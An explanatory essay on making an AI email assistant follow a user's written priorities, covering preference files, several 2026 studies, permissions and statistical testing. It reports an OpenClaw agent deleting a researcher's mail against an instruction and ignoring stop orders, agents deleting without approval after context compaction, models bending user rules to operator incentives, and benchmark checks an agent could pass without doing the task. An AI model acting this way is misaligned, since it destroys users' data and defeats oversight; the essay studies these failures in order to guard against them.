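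Yang and colleagues gave five models the full set of notes, mixed with notes on similar subjects that were irrelevant to the conflict, and had two other models score the answers out of 20. The averages were nearly 15 for preferences that depend on context, just under 12 for conflicting sources and between 10 and 11 for unsettled behaviour. On unsettled behaviour, the five models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for recounting the history accurately but only about 0.7 for asking useful questions. They tended to describe the swings in behaviour and then recommend a fixed routine as though it would last. The scoring was designed to reward questions and caution, and nobody asked real users whether they wanted the questions.

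Simple rules for choosing a side did badly. A majority vote among the notes, for instance, tied in 28% of the context cases. Yang and colleagues had more success when the model chose one of six actions before writing its answer: commit to a recommendation, give conditional advice, ask, verify, wait, or suggest a reversible trial. They told it to pick the least cautious action that the evidence justified, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. All three models became better at matching their confidence to the evidence, although Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little overall because it covered less of what the user needed to decide.

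None of this works unless the memory system has kept the whole conflict. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 46% for MemOS to 92% for Letta. If Dana's system had saved only "Dana doesn't triage email", nothing would have prompted the model to ask.

### What people want done with their own memories

In all of these tests, someone other than the user decided when a preference applied. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had users judge this themselves. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and added recent events from their lives. They then compared pairs of answers to their own past requests. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, one written with nine of the participant's memories and the other with none. The study used three strengths of instruction for using memory.

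| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage overall, and pushing the model to use more of it made people like the answers less. The test requests were chosen because memory changed the answer a good deal, so the figures don't show how often memory helps in general. The result also varied by model. When the instruction pushed memory use moderately, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%.

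Automatic judges would have overstated how often people prefer answers with memory. In comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, as the judge, chose it 67% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would train models to personalise more than people want.

The study's alternative is a reward model that learns from the participants' own choices. A language model scores each pair of answers on 12 features, including whether the memories bear on the request and whether the answer assumes too much about the user. The reward model then estimates the probability that the person prefers the answer with memory:

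$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{12}x_{12})}}$$

Each $x$ is a feature, measured in standard deviations from its average, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weight for the relevance of the memories was 0.386, so one standard deviation more relevance multiplied the odds in favour of memory by $e^{0.386}$, or about 1.5. The weight for unwarranted assumptions about the user was −0.201, so one standard deviation more of them multiplied the odds by about 0.8. The largest weights were for features unrelated to memory, as people preferred longer answers with more headings.

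The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences from people whose judgements weren't in its training data. Always guessing "without memory" would have scored 55%. The reward model's lead was smaller within each answering model, where it beat always guessing the more common choice by 14 points for GPT-5.2, seven for Claude and four for Gemini. There may not be much room for improvement, because when ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they picked the same side in only 74% of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference.

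Nobody has yet used this reward model to train an assistant. It also pools everyone's choices, so it learns how much personalisation people like on average. Dana could want more or less than that, just as her view of email differs from the average, so she still has to write down her own exceptions for an assistant to get them right.

### Writing the limits into the rule

Dana can look for missing limits by taking each priority in her file and trying to think of a situation where it is still true but she wouldn't want the assistant to act on it. *PairPref*'s eight kinds of circumstance make a good checklist. Asking who benefits would have led her to Tomasz's class. Asking about her role might remind her that she is on call for the department one week each term, and asking about time pressure might remind her of the day a grant is due.

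Each priority then needs a scope, its exceptions and a condition for asking. Four more lines would supply most of what her file lacks:

11. These rules are about my own time. Don't assume other people share them.
12. If I've asked for something that can't wait until 16:00, show me replies to that and hold the rest.
13. If a rule and my request conflict and you can't tell which I'd choose, ask one question first.
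14. If I ask what works in general, don't treat my habits as evidence.

Line 11 sets the scope, which should stop the assistant from putting off calls to Dana's colleagues on their behalf. Line 12 is the exception that lets through an offer to take the eleven o'clock class while the dean's figures stay out of sight. Line 13 covers cases where it's unclear whether waiting until the afternoon is safe, such as a class on Thursday. Line 14 covers questions like the one about banning email. If Dana had a preference about tone, it would also need a scope, such as "Be playful with me, but formal in anything you write to other people."

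These lines add about 330 characters, so the file still just fits ChatGPT's free plan. A limit that applies to the whole file should appear once, not after every line. None of these studies tested limits that users wrote for themselves. Such limits should be easier to follow than a general request to be selective, because under line 12 the model only has to judge whether a task can wait. Dana will have to try them on a morning like Tomasz's to find out.

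## What written priorities cannot guarantee

Better wording can fix many of the faults in Dana's file, but some failures have other causes. Her instructions may only partly change the model's default behavior, or the business running the product may have added instructions that compete with hers. And an assistant with the ability to delete email can still do so after reading a rule against it.

### Defaults that yield less than others

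Dana may find it easier to get the assistant to follow her exceptions for her students and her child's school than her rule about the dean. Models learn to be considerate in training, and the exceptions are about looking after people who depend on her, whereas the rule puts her own work ahead of someone else's request.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested a broader version of this idea. They used Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes people by how much weight they give each of 19 values, such as achievement, tolerance or security. They selected 152 very different profiles, eight for each value, from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then gave advice on invented dilemmas where values conflicted. Each method of personalisation produced 20,064 answers.

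GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's own profile. A score of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relationship, and a negative score means the order is partly reversed.

The most effective prompt named only the values that were relevant to the dilemma. For each value $v$, the researchers multiplied its importance to the user, $u_v$, by its relevance to the dilemma, $r_v$ (0, 0.5 or 1). Importance is measured relative to the user's own average, so it can be negative. The prompt told the model to follow the two values with the highest products and to give less weight to relevant values that the user cared little about. The last column of the table shows results for the lowest-scoring group when users are grouped by their most important value.

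| What the model knew about the user | Average score | Lowest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| The values that mattered to the dilemma | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Scores were lowest for users who prioritized self-enhancement (power, status, achievement and material resources). Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults, but they didn't test this.

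The table suggests that some priorities are "harder to steer" partly because the model starts further from them. Given the full profile, the lowest group gained 0.08, half the average gain. With the targeted prompt, it gained 0.27, slightly more than the average of 0.24, but still finished well behind because it started behind. A specific instruction may therefore move the model as far toward an unusual priority as toward any other and still leave the user less well served.

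The same gap between socially and personally focused values appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but neither model is close to the strongest available in late 2026. The effects were also hard for people to see. When 51 participants rated answers on a six-point scale, the targeted prompt raised ratings of the chosen values by only 0.19 points.

If email decisions follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested here, Dana's assistant would err mostly by stretching the exception for students and giving way to the dean too often. She could counter this by stating the priority where the decision arises, for example by adding to her briefing playbook that the dean's requests wait even when they sound urgent. Saying what ranks low should also help, because the answers matched users' profiles less well when the researchers removed that part of the prompt.

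### A changed answer can be further from the target

An assistant that behaves differently after reading Dana's file hasn't necessarily come closer to what she wants. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the two things separately. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which records people's social, political and moral views in many countries. The target was the spread of answers that people in a given country had chosen, across 13 combinations of language and country. *Directional alignment* is then

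$$\text{directional alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

Here $B$ is the model's answer to the plain question in English, $R$ is its answer after the prompt mentions a country, $H$ is the spread of human answers, and $d$ is a distance from 0 to 1. If the distance falls from 0.34 to 0.27, the score is 0.07. A negative score means the prompt moved the answer away from the target.

The table compares a prompt that stated the user's country with one that asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer. "Change" is how far the answers moved in any direction.

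| Model | Change, country stated | Directional alignment | Change, prediction | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Stating the country in the prompt changed GPT-5.4's answers a good deal but brought them hardly any closer to the target, and it moved Qwen's slightly further from it. The prompt included no instruction to adapt, so this is a weak test of personalisation. Alignment improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on democracy and trust in institutions.

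These targets are groups, and a model that matched a country's answers perfectly could still be wrong about any one person who lives there. But the same calculation works for an individual. Suppose Dana's file changes 46 of 200 decisions, correcting 26 and making 20 wrong that were right before. The change is 0.23, so she would notice that her assistant behaved differently, but the directional alignment is only 0.03.

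The results also suggest trying a question that asks the model for a prediction, such as "Which of these would Dana want to see before 16:00?", because a description of Dana leaves open whether the model should adapt to it.

### Instructions the user can't see

The operator, the business that runs Dana's mail product, can give the model instructions that outrank hers, and she usually can't read them. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* that some models sorting an inbox departed from the user's stated rules when the operator's performance measure conflicted with them. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did this, and GPT-5.5 barely did. The general framing of the operator's instructions had more effect than the stated incentive.

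A conflict like this needn't involve bad intentions. A mail company might judge its assistant by how many messages people answer each day, which would be reasonable for most customers but would directly conflict with Dana's priorities for the morning.

Dana would find it hard to tell this had happened. An email in the wrong place looks the same whether the cause is an operator's instruction, the model's default or a misreading. If the assistant has hidden the email, she may not see it. Asking the assistant is a weak check, because it may have instructions to keep its system prompt confidential, and its account of its own behaviour may be wrong.

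She can at least look for the errors by opening her mailbox directly and reading a random sample of the messages the assistant held. If it wrongly held 10 out of 200, a sample of 30 has about an 81% chance of including one or more of them. To find the cause, she could give the same messages and the same file to another product that uses the same model. If the errors disappear, the first product's instructions or settings probably caused them. In that case, rewriting the file probably won't help, and she needs to change a setting or use a different product.

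### The agent that emptied an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can carry out tasks there without supervision. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting her mail anyway.

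Her screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out everything old. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three orders to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Fortune, 2026), Ahmed reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake", having tried the agent on a small test inbox before using it on the real one.

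Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. The agent replied that it did, and that it had violated the instruction. It said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and had now added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval first.

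Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her instruction. The agent's claim to remember the instruction seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence either way because her question had just repeated the instruction. Another possible cause is a leftover "be proactive" instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files but hadn't yet worked out whether she had missed something. The published accounts all depend on her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raises the possibility that the story isn't real.

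Experiments make her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gave a similar inbox task and almost the same instruction to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The agent never deleted anything without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction.

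Instructions also get lost in real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user constraints from 44 coding sessions and found that compaction summaries dropped 19% of them. The summaries dropped 6% of the constraints on what to build but 36% of those on how to work, such as "ask me before you delete anything."

Compaction therefore probably caused the first deletions, though this has not been established. It does not explain well why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, since those messages were new. PC Gamer reports a reply on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. If so, the program presumably treats the word alone as a command and passes anything longer to the model as text.

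### Why some actions need a lock

The rule in the agent's memory file may help, because a program can load it again after compaction, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that the agent still deleted email without approval in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated immediately after compaction. A stronger model might do better, but repeating the instruction did not remove the agent's ability to delete email.

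A small failure rate matters more when an action is hard to undo. Dana can tolerate one badly ordered briefing in 100, but not one deleted inbox. If an assistant breaks a rule in 1% of sessions, independently each time, the chance of at least one breach in 100 sessions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

A *permission* is a limit that software enforces whatever the model writes. If Dana's mail account gives the assistant read-only access, the server will refuse a request to delete a message even when the model has lost or misread her rule. A confirmation step works similarly, with the program holding the action until she approves it. Her playbook already tells the assistant to ask before it sends, accepts or declines anything, but as a written instruction that has the same weakness as Yue's. She can match the control to the cost of a mistake:

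| What the assistant does | What a mistake costs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks and summarises mail | Some of her attention | Preference file and playbook |
| Archives or labels mail | A search, if she notices | Written rules, plus a log and an undo button |
| Sends, accepts or declines | Other people may act on it | The program waits for her approval |
| Deletes mail | Possibly the only copy | No permission to delete |

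The limit has to cover every way the assistant could take the action. Yue's agent deleted mail by running commands on her computer, so removing a delete button from its list of tools might not have stopped it. Restricting the login the assistant uses is safer. Dana also needs a way to stop the assistant that doesn't depend on the model reading her message, and she should test it from her phone before she needs it.

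If the assistant asks her to approve every label, each request will interrupt her writing, and she will soon approve them without reading them. It makes sense to reserve confirmation for actions that are harmful if wrong or hard to reverse, and to have the program show exactly what will happen, such as the list of people who will receive a message.

Permissions can't replace the preference file, because they contain no information about what matters to Dana. Read-only access would have protected Yue's emails, but an assistant limited to it can still put the dean first in the morning.

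### Training on one person

Another approach is to change the model itself with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In principle, a company could train one on each user's decisions and load it whenever that user signs in. It would take up no room in the context window, and compaction couldn't remove it.

Gârbacea, who expects training to change a model more deeply than prompts do, argues that running many adapters is manageable. One system she cites serves thousands of them on a single graphics processor. Moving that much data through memory is still a problem, and so is handling new users with no history. She also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark, but those gains are over models with no personalisation, so they don't show what training adds to a good prompt.

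Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each value on pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one not, then loaded the adapters for the two values that mattered most to the user in each dilemma. The adapters alone scored 0.38, about the same as the targeted prompt. Using both raised the score to 0.52, and the lowest-scoring group rose from 0.23 with the prompt alone to 0.41. So training can shift some defaults further than text does, though it works best alongside text.

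Adding the adapters lowered an automatic judge's average rating of the answers' reasoning from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Human readers' ratings fell less, from 4.0 to 3.9. The adapters were for values shared by many people, and neither source tests an adapter trained on one person's daily priorities.

For Dana, training would bring new problems. Only eight of her 200 or so labelled decisions are interruptions, so the training data might include just one or two examples involving the school, a case she can cover in a written sentence. If the adapter learned from her behaviour instead of her considered verdicts, it could also learn her habit of checking mail at half past nine. Gârbacea warns that systems fitted closely to current preferences may discourage people from revising them, and wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned. Dana can do all of that with a text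 file, but she can't read an adapter's weights or delete a line from them when the grant is in. An adapter is also made for a particular model, so a new model would generally need new training.

An adapter also would not override an operator's instructions or stop an agent from deleting mail. If Dana's product offered adapters, one might help with a default that stays the same however she words her priorities. Until then, her 200 labelled decisions are more useful for checking whether her written priorities work.

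## Testing whether the correction works

Dana's first few mornings with her preference file have gone better. To find out whether it is responsible, she has to run the same emails through the assistant with and without the file, then compare both sets of answers with her own.

She kept 100 labelled emails out of the drafting. She would want to see only about four of them before 16:00, so "should this interrupt me?" gives her few cases of one kind to learn from. For this test she gives each email one of three labels: show it before 16:00, answer it that afternoon, or leave it for another day. She then works through these steps:

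1. Run all 100 emails with no file, playbook or memory, each in a new conversation and from its saved copy.
2. Run them again with the file and change nothing else. The two runs should fall on the same day, because the company may update the product overnight.
3. Test the playbook and the memory in separate comparisons. If she switches on all three at once and the score rises, she won't know which one to keep. Before each email in the memory test, she restores the same set of notes, because the assistant might otherwise save something from one test email and use it on the next.
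4. Repeat every run three times and take the majority answer for each email. If the three answers all differ, the email counts as wrong.
5. List the emails that the file fixed and, separately, the ones it broke.

The repeats matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a customer-service agent on the same 115 tasks three times without changing anything. The standard deviation of its success rate was between 1.2 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on which model played the customer, so a gain of two or three points in one run could disappear in the next. Dana can measure how much her own assistant varies by running it twice without the file and counting the answers that change. Running the same 100 emails three times still gives her a sample of 100, not 300, when she works out how far to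 trust the result.

### Fourteen fixed, four broken

Suppose the assistant gets 60 emails right without the file and 70 with it.

| | Right with the file | Wrong with the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 56 | 4 |
| **Wrong without it** | 14 | 26 |

The file fixed 14 decisions and broke 4. The other 82 emails came out equally right or wrong both times, so they don't help to decide which version is better. The exact McNemar test uses only the 18 that changed. If the file made no real difference, each change would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like the toss of a fair coin. The test works out how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, in either direction:

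$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{18}{0}+\binom{18}{1}+\binom{18}{2}+\binom{18}{3}+\binom{18}{4}}{2^{18}} = 2 \times \frac{4{,}048}{262{,}144} \approx 0.03$$

A useless file would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time, so Dana has fairly good evidence that hers helps. If her file had fixed 9 and broken 4, accuracy would have risen from 60 to 65, but $p$ would be about 0.27, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

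Using the same emails both times makes the test more sensitive. If she had scored 60 out of 100 on one set of emails and 70 out of 100 on a different set, the usual comparison of two percentages would give a $p$ of about 0.14. But when only five decisions change, $p$ can't fall below 0.06 even if all five are fixes, so a small edit to the file will rarely pass on 100 emails, however good it is.

A significant result doesn't settle whether to keep the file, because the test treats all mistakes alike. Dana should read the four emails that the assistant handled correctly without the file and incorrectly with it. If one is an urgent message from the school that the assistant now holds until 16:00, the file has done more harm than good by her own standard, since she would accept a hundred needless interruptions to avoid that delay.

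The 100 emails also contain too few of her exceptions to test them well. Even if the assistant correctly handled all eight interruptions in her original 200, a true failure rate as high as 31% would still be consistent with that record, since eight successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. It would take about 60 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. She won't find 60 real messages from the school, so she should add older ones and invent variations: a new sender address, a message in the school's newsletter template that turns out to be urgent, a call from the childminder. She scores these separately and uses them to check for particular failures, not to estimate how often they happen.

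Once Dana has read the four broken cases and reworded a rule to fix them, a better score on the same 100 held-out emails is only weak evidence that the file has improved. Trying many versions also makes a good score less reliable. If she tested ten useless versions of the file, each on fresh emails, there would be up to a 22% chance that at least one looked like a significant improvement. She can use half of her emails while editing and keep the other half for one final comparison, though with 50 emails the gain has to be larger to be detected.

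### Recall, compliance, judgement and satisfaction

Dana's test counts decisions, but developers and researchers also test other things under the name of personalisation, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another. At least four are worth separating:

- *Recall* is whether the assistant can report the preference. Dana asks, "When do I read email?" and it answers, "At 16:00."
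- *Compliance* is whether it acts on the preference when nobody mentions it. She says good morning, and it leaves out the dean's message.
- *Judgement* is whether it knows when to set the preference aside, as on the morning when Tomasz's class needed a teacher.
- *Satisfaction* is whether she likes the result once she has it. The assistant might follow her file perfectly and leave her anxious all morning about what she can't see.

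Recall is the easiest thing to test and the least informative. The model that called a loan officer "Financial Wizard" could still list every preference it had stored. But if Dana's assistant can't recall a preference, she should first check whether the file loaded.

Two older benchmarks focus on memory. LongMemEval (2024) asks questions about facts scattered through a long chat history, some of which change along the way. PersonaMem (2025) goes partly beyond recall, since the model has to choose the reply that suits a simulated user whose circumstances and tastes have changed over many sessions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, which mainly tests whether models follow a user's preferences, using 3,000 pairs of a preference and a question across 20 topics. In the February 2025 results, models that weren't reminded of the preference followed it less than 10%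 of the time after only ten turns of conversation. A recent model with memory can do much better, as the GPT-5.6 Sol results on travel planning show, although the tasks are different.

Later benchmarks, including BenchPreS, PairPref and PersistBench, test judgement. Satisfaction is tested least, because testing it requires users who can judge answers about their own lives. The comparison that used participants' own ChatGPT histories is one of the few examples.

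Dana can use ten saved mornings to test whether she prefers briefings written with the file. For each morning, the assistant writes two briefings, one with the file and one without, and someone else shuffles each pair. If she prefers the version with the file nine times out of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation ($p \approx 0.02$), while eight out of ten is less convincing ($p \approx 0.11$). She will often guess which is which, because one of them opens with email. She would also be reading all ten pairs at once, in a calm hour, so she should do a second check on working days. She could toss a coin each evening to decide whether the assistant gets the file the next day, then note at 16:00 that day how it went.

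### When the check is easier than the task

A test can also fail by counting the wrong thing. Successful commands, for example, are poor evidence that an assistant did what the user asked. *EmailBench* (September 2026) tested eight models on 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox, using 258 automatic checks and 211 rubrics that a language model applied. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands to the mail program ran without an error.

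One task tells the agent to create a folder called Projects with subfolders named Raptor, Dynegy and FERC, and to move every email that mentions one of those names into the matching subfolder. Five automatic checks confirm that folders with the four names exist and that the agent moved at least three emails. An agent could create all four folders at the same level, move three unrelated emails and pass all five checks. The checks for a second task confirm that the agent moved particular emails, but not where it moved them.

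The rubrics cover much of what the checks miss. For the Projects task, the rubric requires the right folder structure and the right emails in each subfolder. The checks and the rubric each count for half the score, and the pass mark is 0.5, so an agent could pass by satisfying only the checks. *EmailBench* prevents this by marking the rubric as critical, so an agent that fails it fails the whole task. In the inbox-sorting run where Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped too early, the model passed all six automatic checks and scored exactly 0.50, but failed because of the rubric.

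But the judge, the model that applies the rubric, receives only the agent's final answer and a shortened record of its commands, with at most 100 characters of each command and 200 of each result. Eight email identifiers nearly fill 100 characters, so if the record lists them before the destination folder, as the tool's definition does, the folder is cut off and the judge has to rely on the agent's account of where the emails went. The designers also haven't compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, and each model attempted each task only once.

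Automatic checks can also be too strict. One was meant to look for a percentage in the answer but treated its search pattern as literal text, so it failed an answer containing "100.0%".

For Dana, the solution is to compare individual messages rather than totals. If four emails warrant an interruption and the assistant interrupts her four times, the totals match even if it interrupted her for four other emails.

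### Agreement with a larger model

*Argo* raises a different problem because its email-labelling system is scored on agreement with GPT-4.1, not with a user. The system rates each message's priority from 1 to 5 and marks whether it is urgent and whether it needs a reply, action or a meeting. Ray and colleagues also used GPT-4.1's labels for training and for choosing the settings. Their upper limit is an ideal system that picks GPT-4.1's answer whenever any of the smaller models gives it. They leave feedback from users to future work.

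A high score on such a test can't show that a priority gap has closed. Suppose GPT-4.1 agrees with Dana on a share $g$ of her emails, and a cheaper system agrees with GPT-4.1 on a share $a$. The cheaper system's agreement with Dana must then satisfy

$$a + g - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement with Dana} \;\le\; 1 - |a - g|$$

If GPT-4.1 judges 60% of Dana's emails correctly and the cheaper system agrees with it on 95%, the cheaper system is right on between 55% and 65% of them. Despite its score of 95%, it repeats nearly all of GPT-4.1's mistakes. A system that made every decision as Dana would agrees with GPT-4.1 only 60% of the time. On such a test, each mistake that her file corrected would lower the assistant's score.

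A stronger reference model would raise $g$ only where the mistakes come from a lack of skill. If the mistakes come from not knowing Dana, the reference model needs her priorities too, but once it has read her file, it can't independently check whether the file describes those priorities accurately.

### Users played by models

Labelling emails is tedious, so Dana might ask a model to play her and judge the results. Researchers often test agents this way, and two studies have compared such simulated users with people.

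Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers were easier to serve, tending to give all the details at once and rarely getting annoyed. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the researchers used these findings to write a more realistic prompt for one model, some of its habits became more human but its overall resemblance to people fell.

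Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, or 60%. Chance explains part of the first gap, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes, but it explains little of the second. The average mismatch between simulation and people was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

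Both studies measured whether an agent completed a set task, and the human participants were playing a role from written instructions. Simulating Dana is harder because no instructions contain her full priorities. A model working from her file will approve of whatever follows the file and will miss the childminder, as the file did. It can still help with rehearsals. For instance, it could type twenty versions of "show me my inbox" at ten o'clock, and Dana could check that the assistant asks once and then complies.

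### Models as judges

Using a model to grade the assistant's replies has similar problems. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on 403 invented conversations, each with one reply that used the user's history properly and one with a planted error. In one example, a user who had asked for online-only options later says that a mixture of online and in-person is better, but the faulty reply still includes only online options. The grader has to decide whether each reply uses the user's history correctly, too little or too much.

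Human annotators recognised 94.4% of the replies that made too little use of the user's history, while the best model reported for that comparison recognised 63.9%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 replies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Pointing the models to the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly.

The models labelled 26.6% of the replies that ignored a preference as making *too much* use of one. If Dana's assistant ignored her rules and put the dean first, a judge that made this mistake would label the reply as applying them too rigidly. When revising her file, she might then weaken a rule she should have strengthened.

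Model judges can also be too generous to personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people rated personalised answers as no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. Models also marked 20% to 40% more facts about a user as relevant to a request than people did. The conversations came from real users, but other people did the judging, and they often disagreed. When three annotators judged whether a model had described a user correctly, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.31. The GPT-5.2 judge was also too generous in the study where people judged answers to their own requests.

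Newer models may make better judges. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which covers website and app design advice, GPT-5.4 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.48 and GPT-5.5 at 0.59, while two human experts agreed with each other at 0.72 on average. But these scores measure agreement with experts about what is good for users in general. A model that matched Lucca's two annotators perfectly would still have done little better than chance at predicting which emails the inbox owner thought needed a reply.

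A model judge is more useful when it also reports how certain it is. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found low and inconsistent agreement when models judged people's preferences from short descriptions. When the models also stated their certainty, agreement rose above 80% on the yes-or-no questions where they were most certain. Dana could let a model sort the cases it is most certain about in a large batch and look at the rest herself, as long as she also checks some of the ones it sorted.

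She can score most of her test without a judge, because the assistant picks one of three labels and she can compare its choice with hers in a spreadsheet. For a written briefing, she can check which messages it mentions and whether they come before her writing goal. Only qualities such as tone need an opinion, and hers is the relevant one. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that real users of a personalised research tool found errors that model judges had missed, and recommends treating simulated tests as preliminary. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then check the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

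### Running the test again

A correction that works in December may stop working by March because the model, the product or Dana's life has changed. Each kind of change needs a slightly different check.

When the model changes, she should rerun the emails with and without the file. If she tests only with the file and the score rises from 70 to 74, she may credit the file even if the new model would have scored 75 without it. The product can also change while the model stays the same, as when OpenAI altered the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt. Companies don't always announce such changes, so a short monthly test is worthwhile. It can use twenty emails, including her exceptions and the cases that earlier versions got wrong. That is too few to measure accuracy but enough to catch an obvious failure, such as a file that no longer loads.

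When her life changes, the old labels may be wrong. If Farid finishes his doctorate and leaves, the assistant will still score well on the test for interrupting her whenever he writes. Before rerunning anything, she relabels a few dozen of the old emails without looking at her earlier answers. If many of the labels change, she needs new cases and probably a new file. Ray and colleagues update *Argo*'s settings once a day, or sooner if the incoming mail starts to look different, but they use fresh labels from GPT-4.1, which can detect a change in the mail but not that the recipient has taken a new job and now cares about different messages.

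Dana can also use each rerun to shorten the file. She removes one line, runs the emails again and sees which decisions change. If none do, the line may be redundant, perhaps because a newer model behaves that way by default. Before deleting it, she should also run the cases she wrote for that line, because a rule about a sick child matters a great deal to her but won't affect 100 ordinary emails. She should then rerun the whole set after each deletion, because two lines can have the same effect. Removing either one would change nothing, but removing both could let the dean interrupt her morning again.
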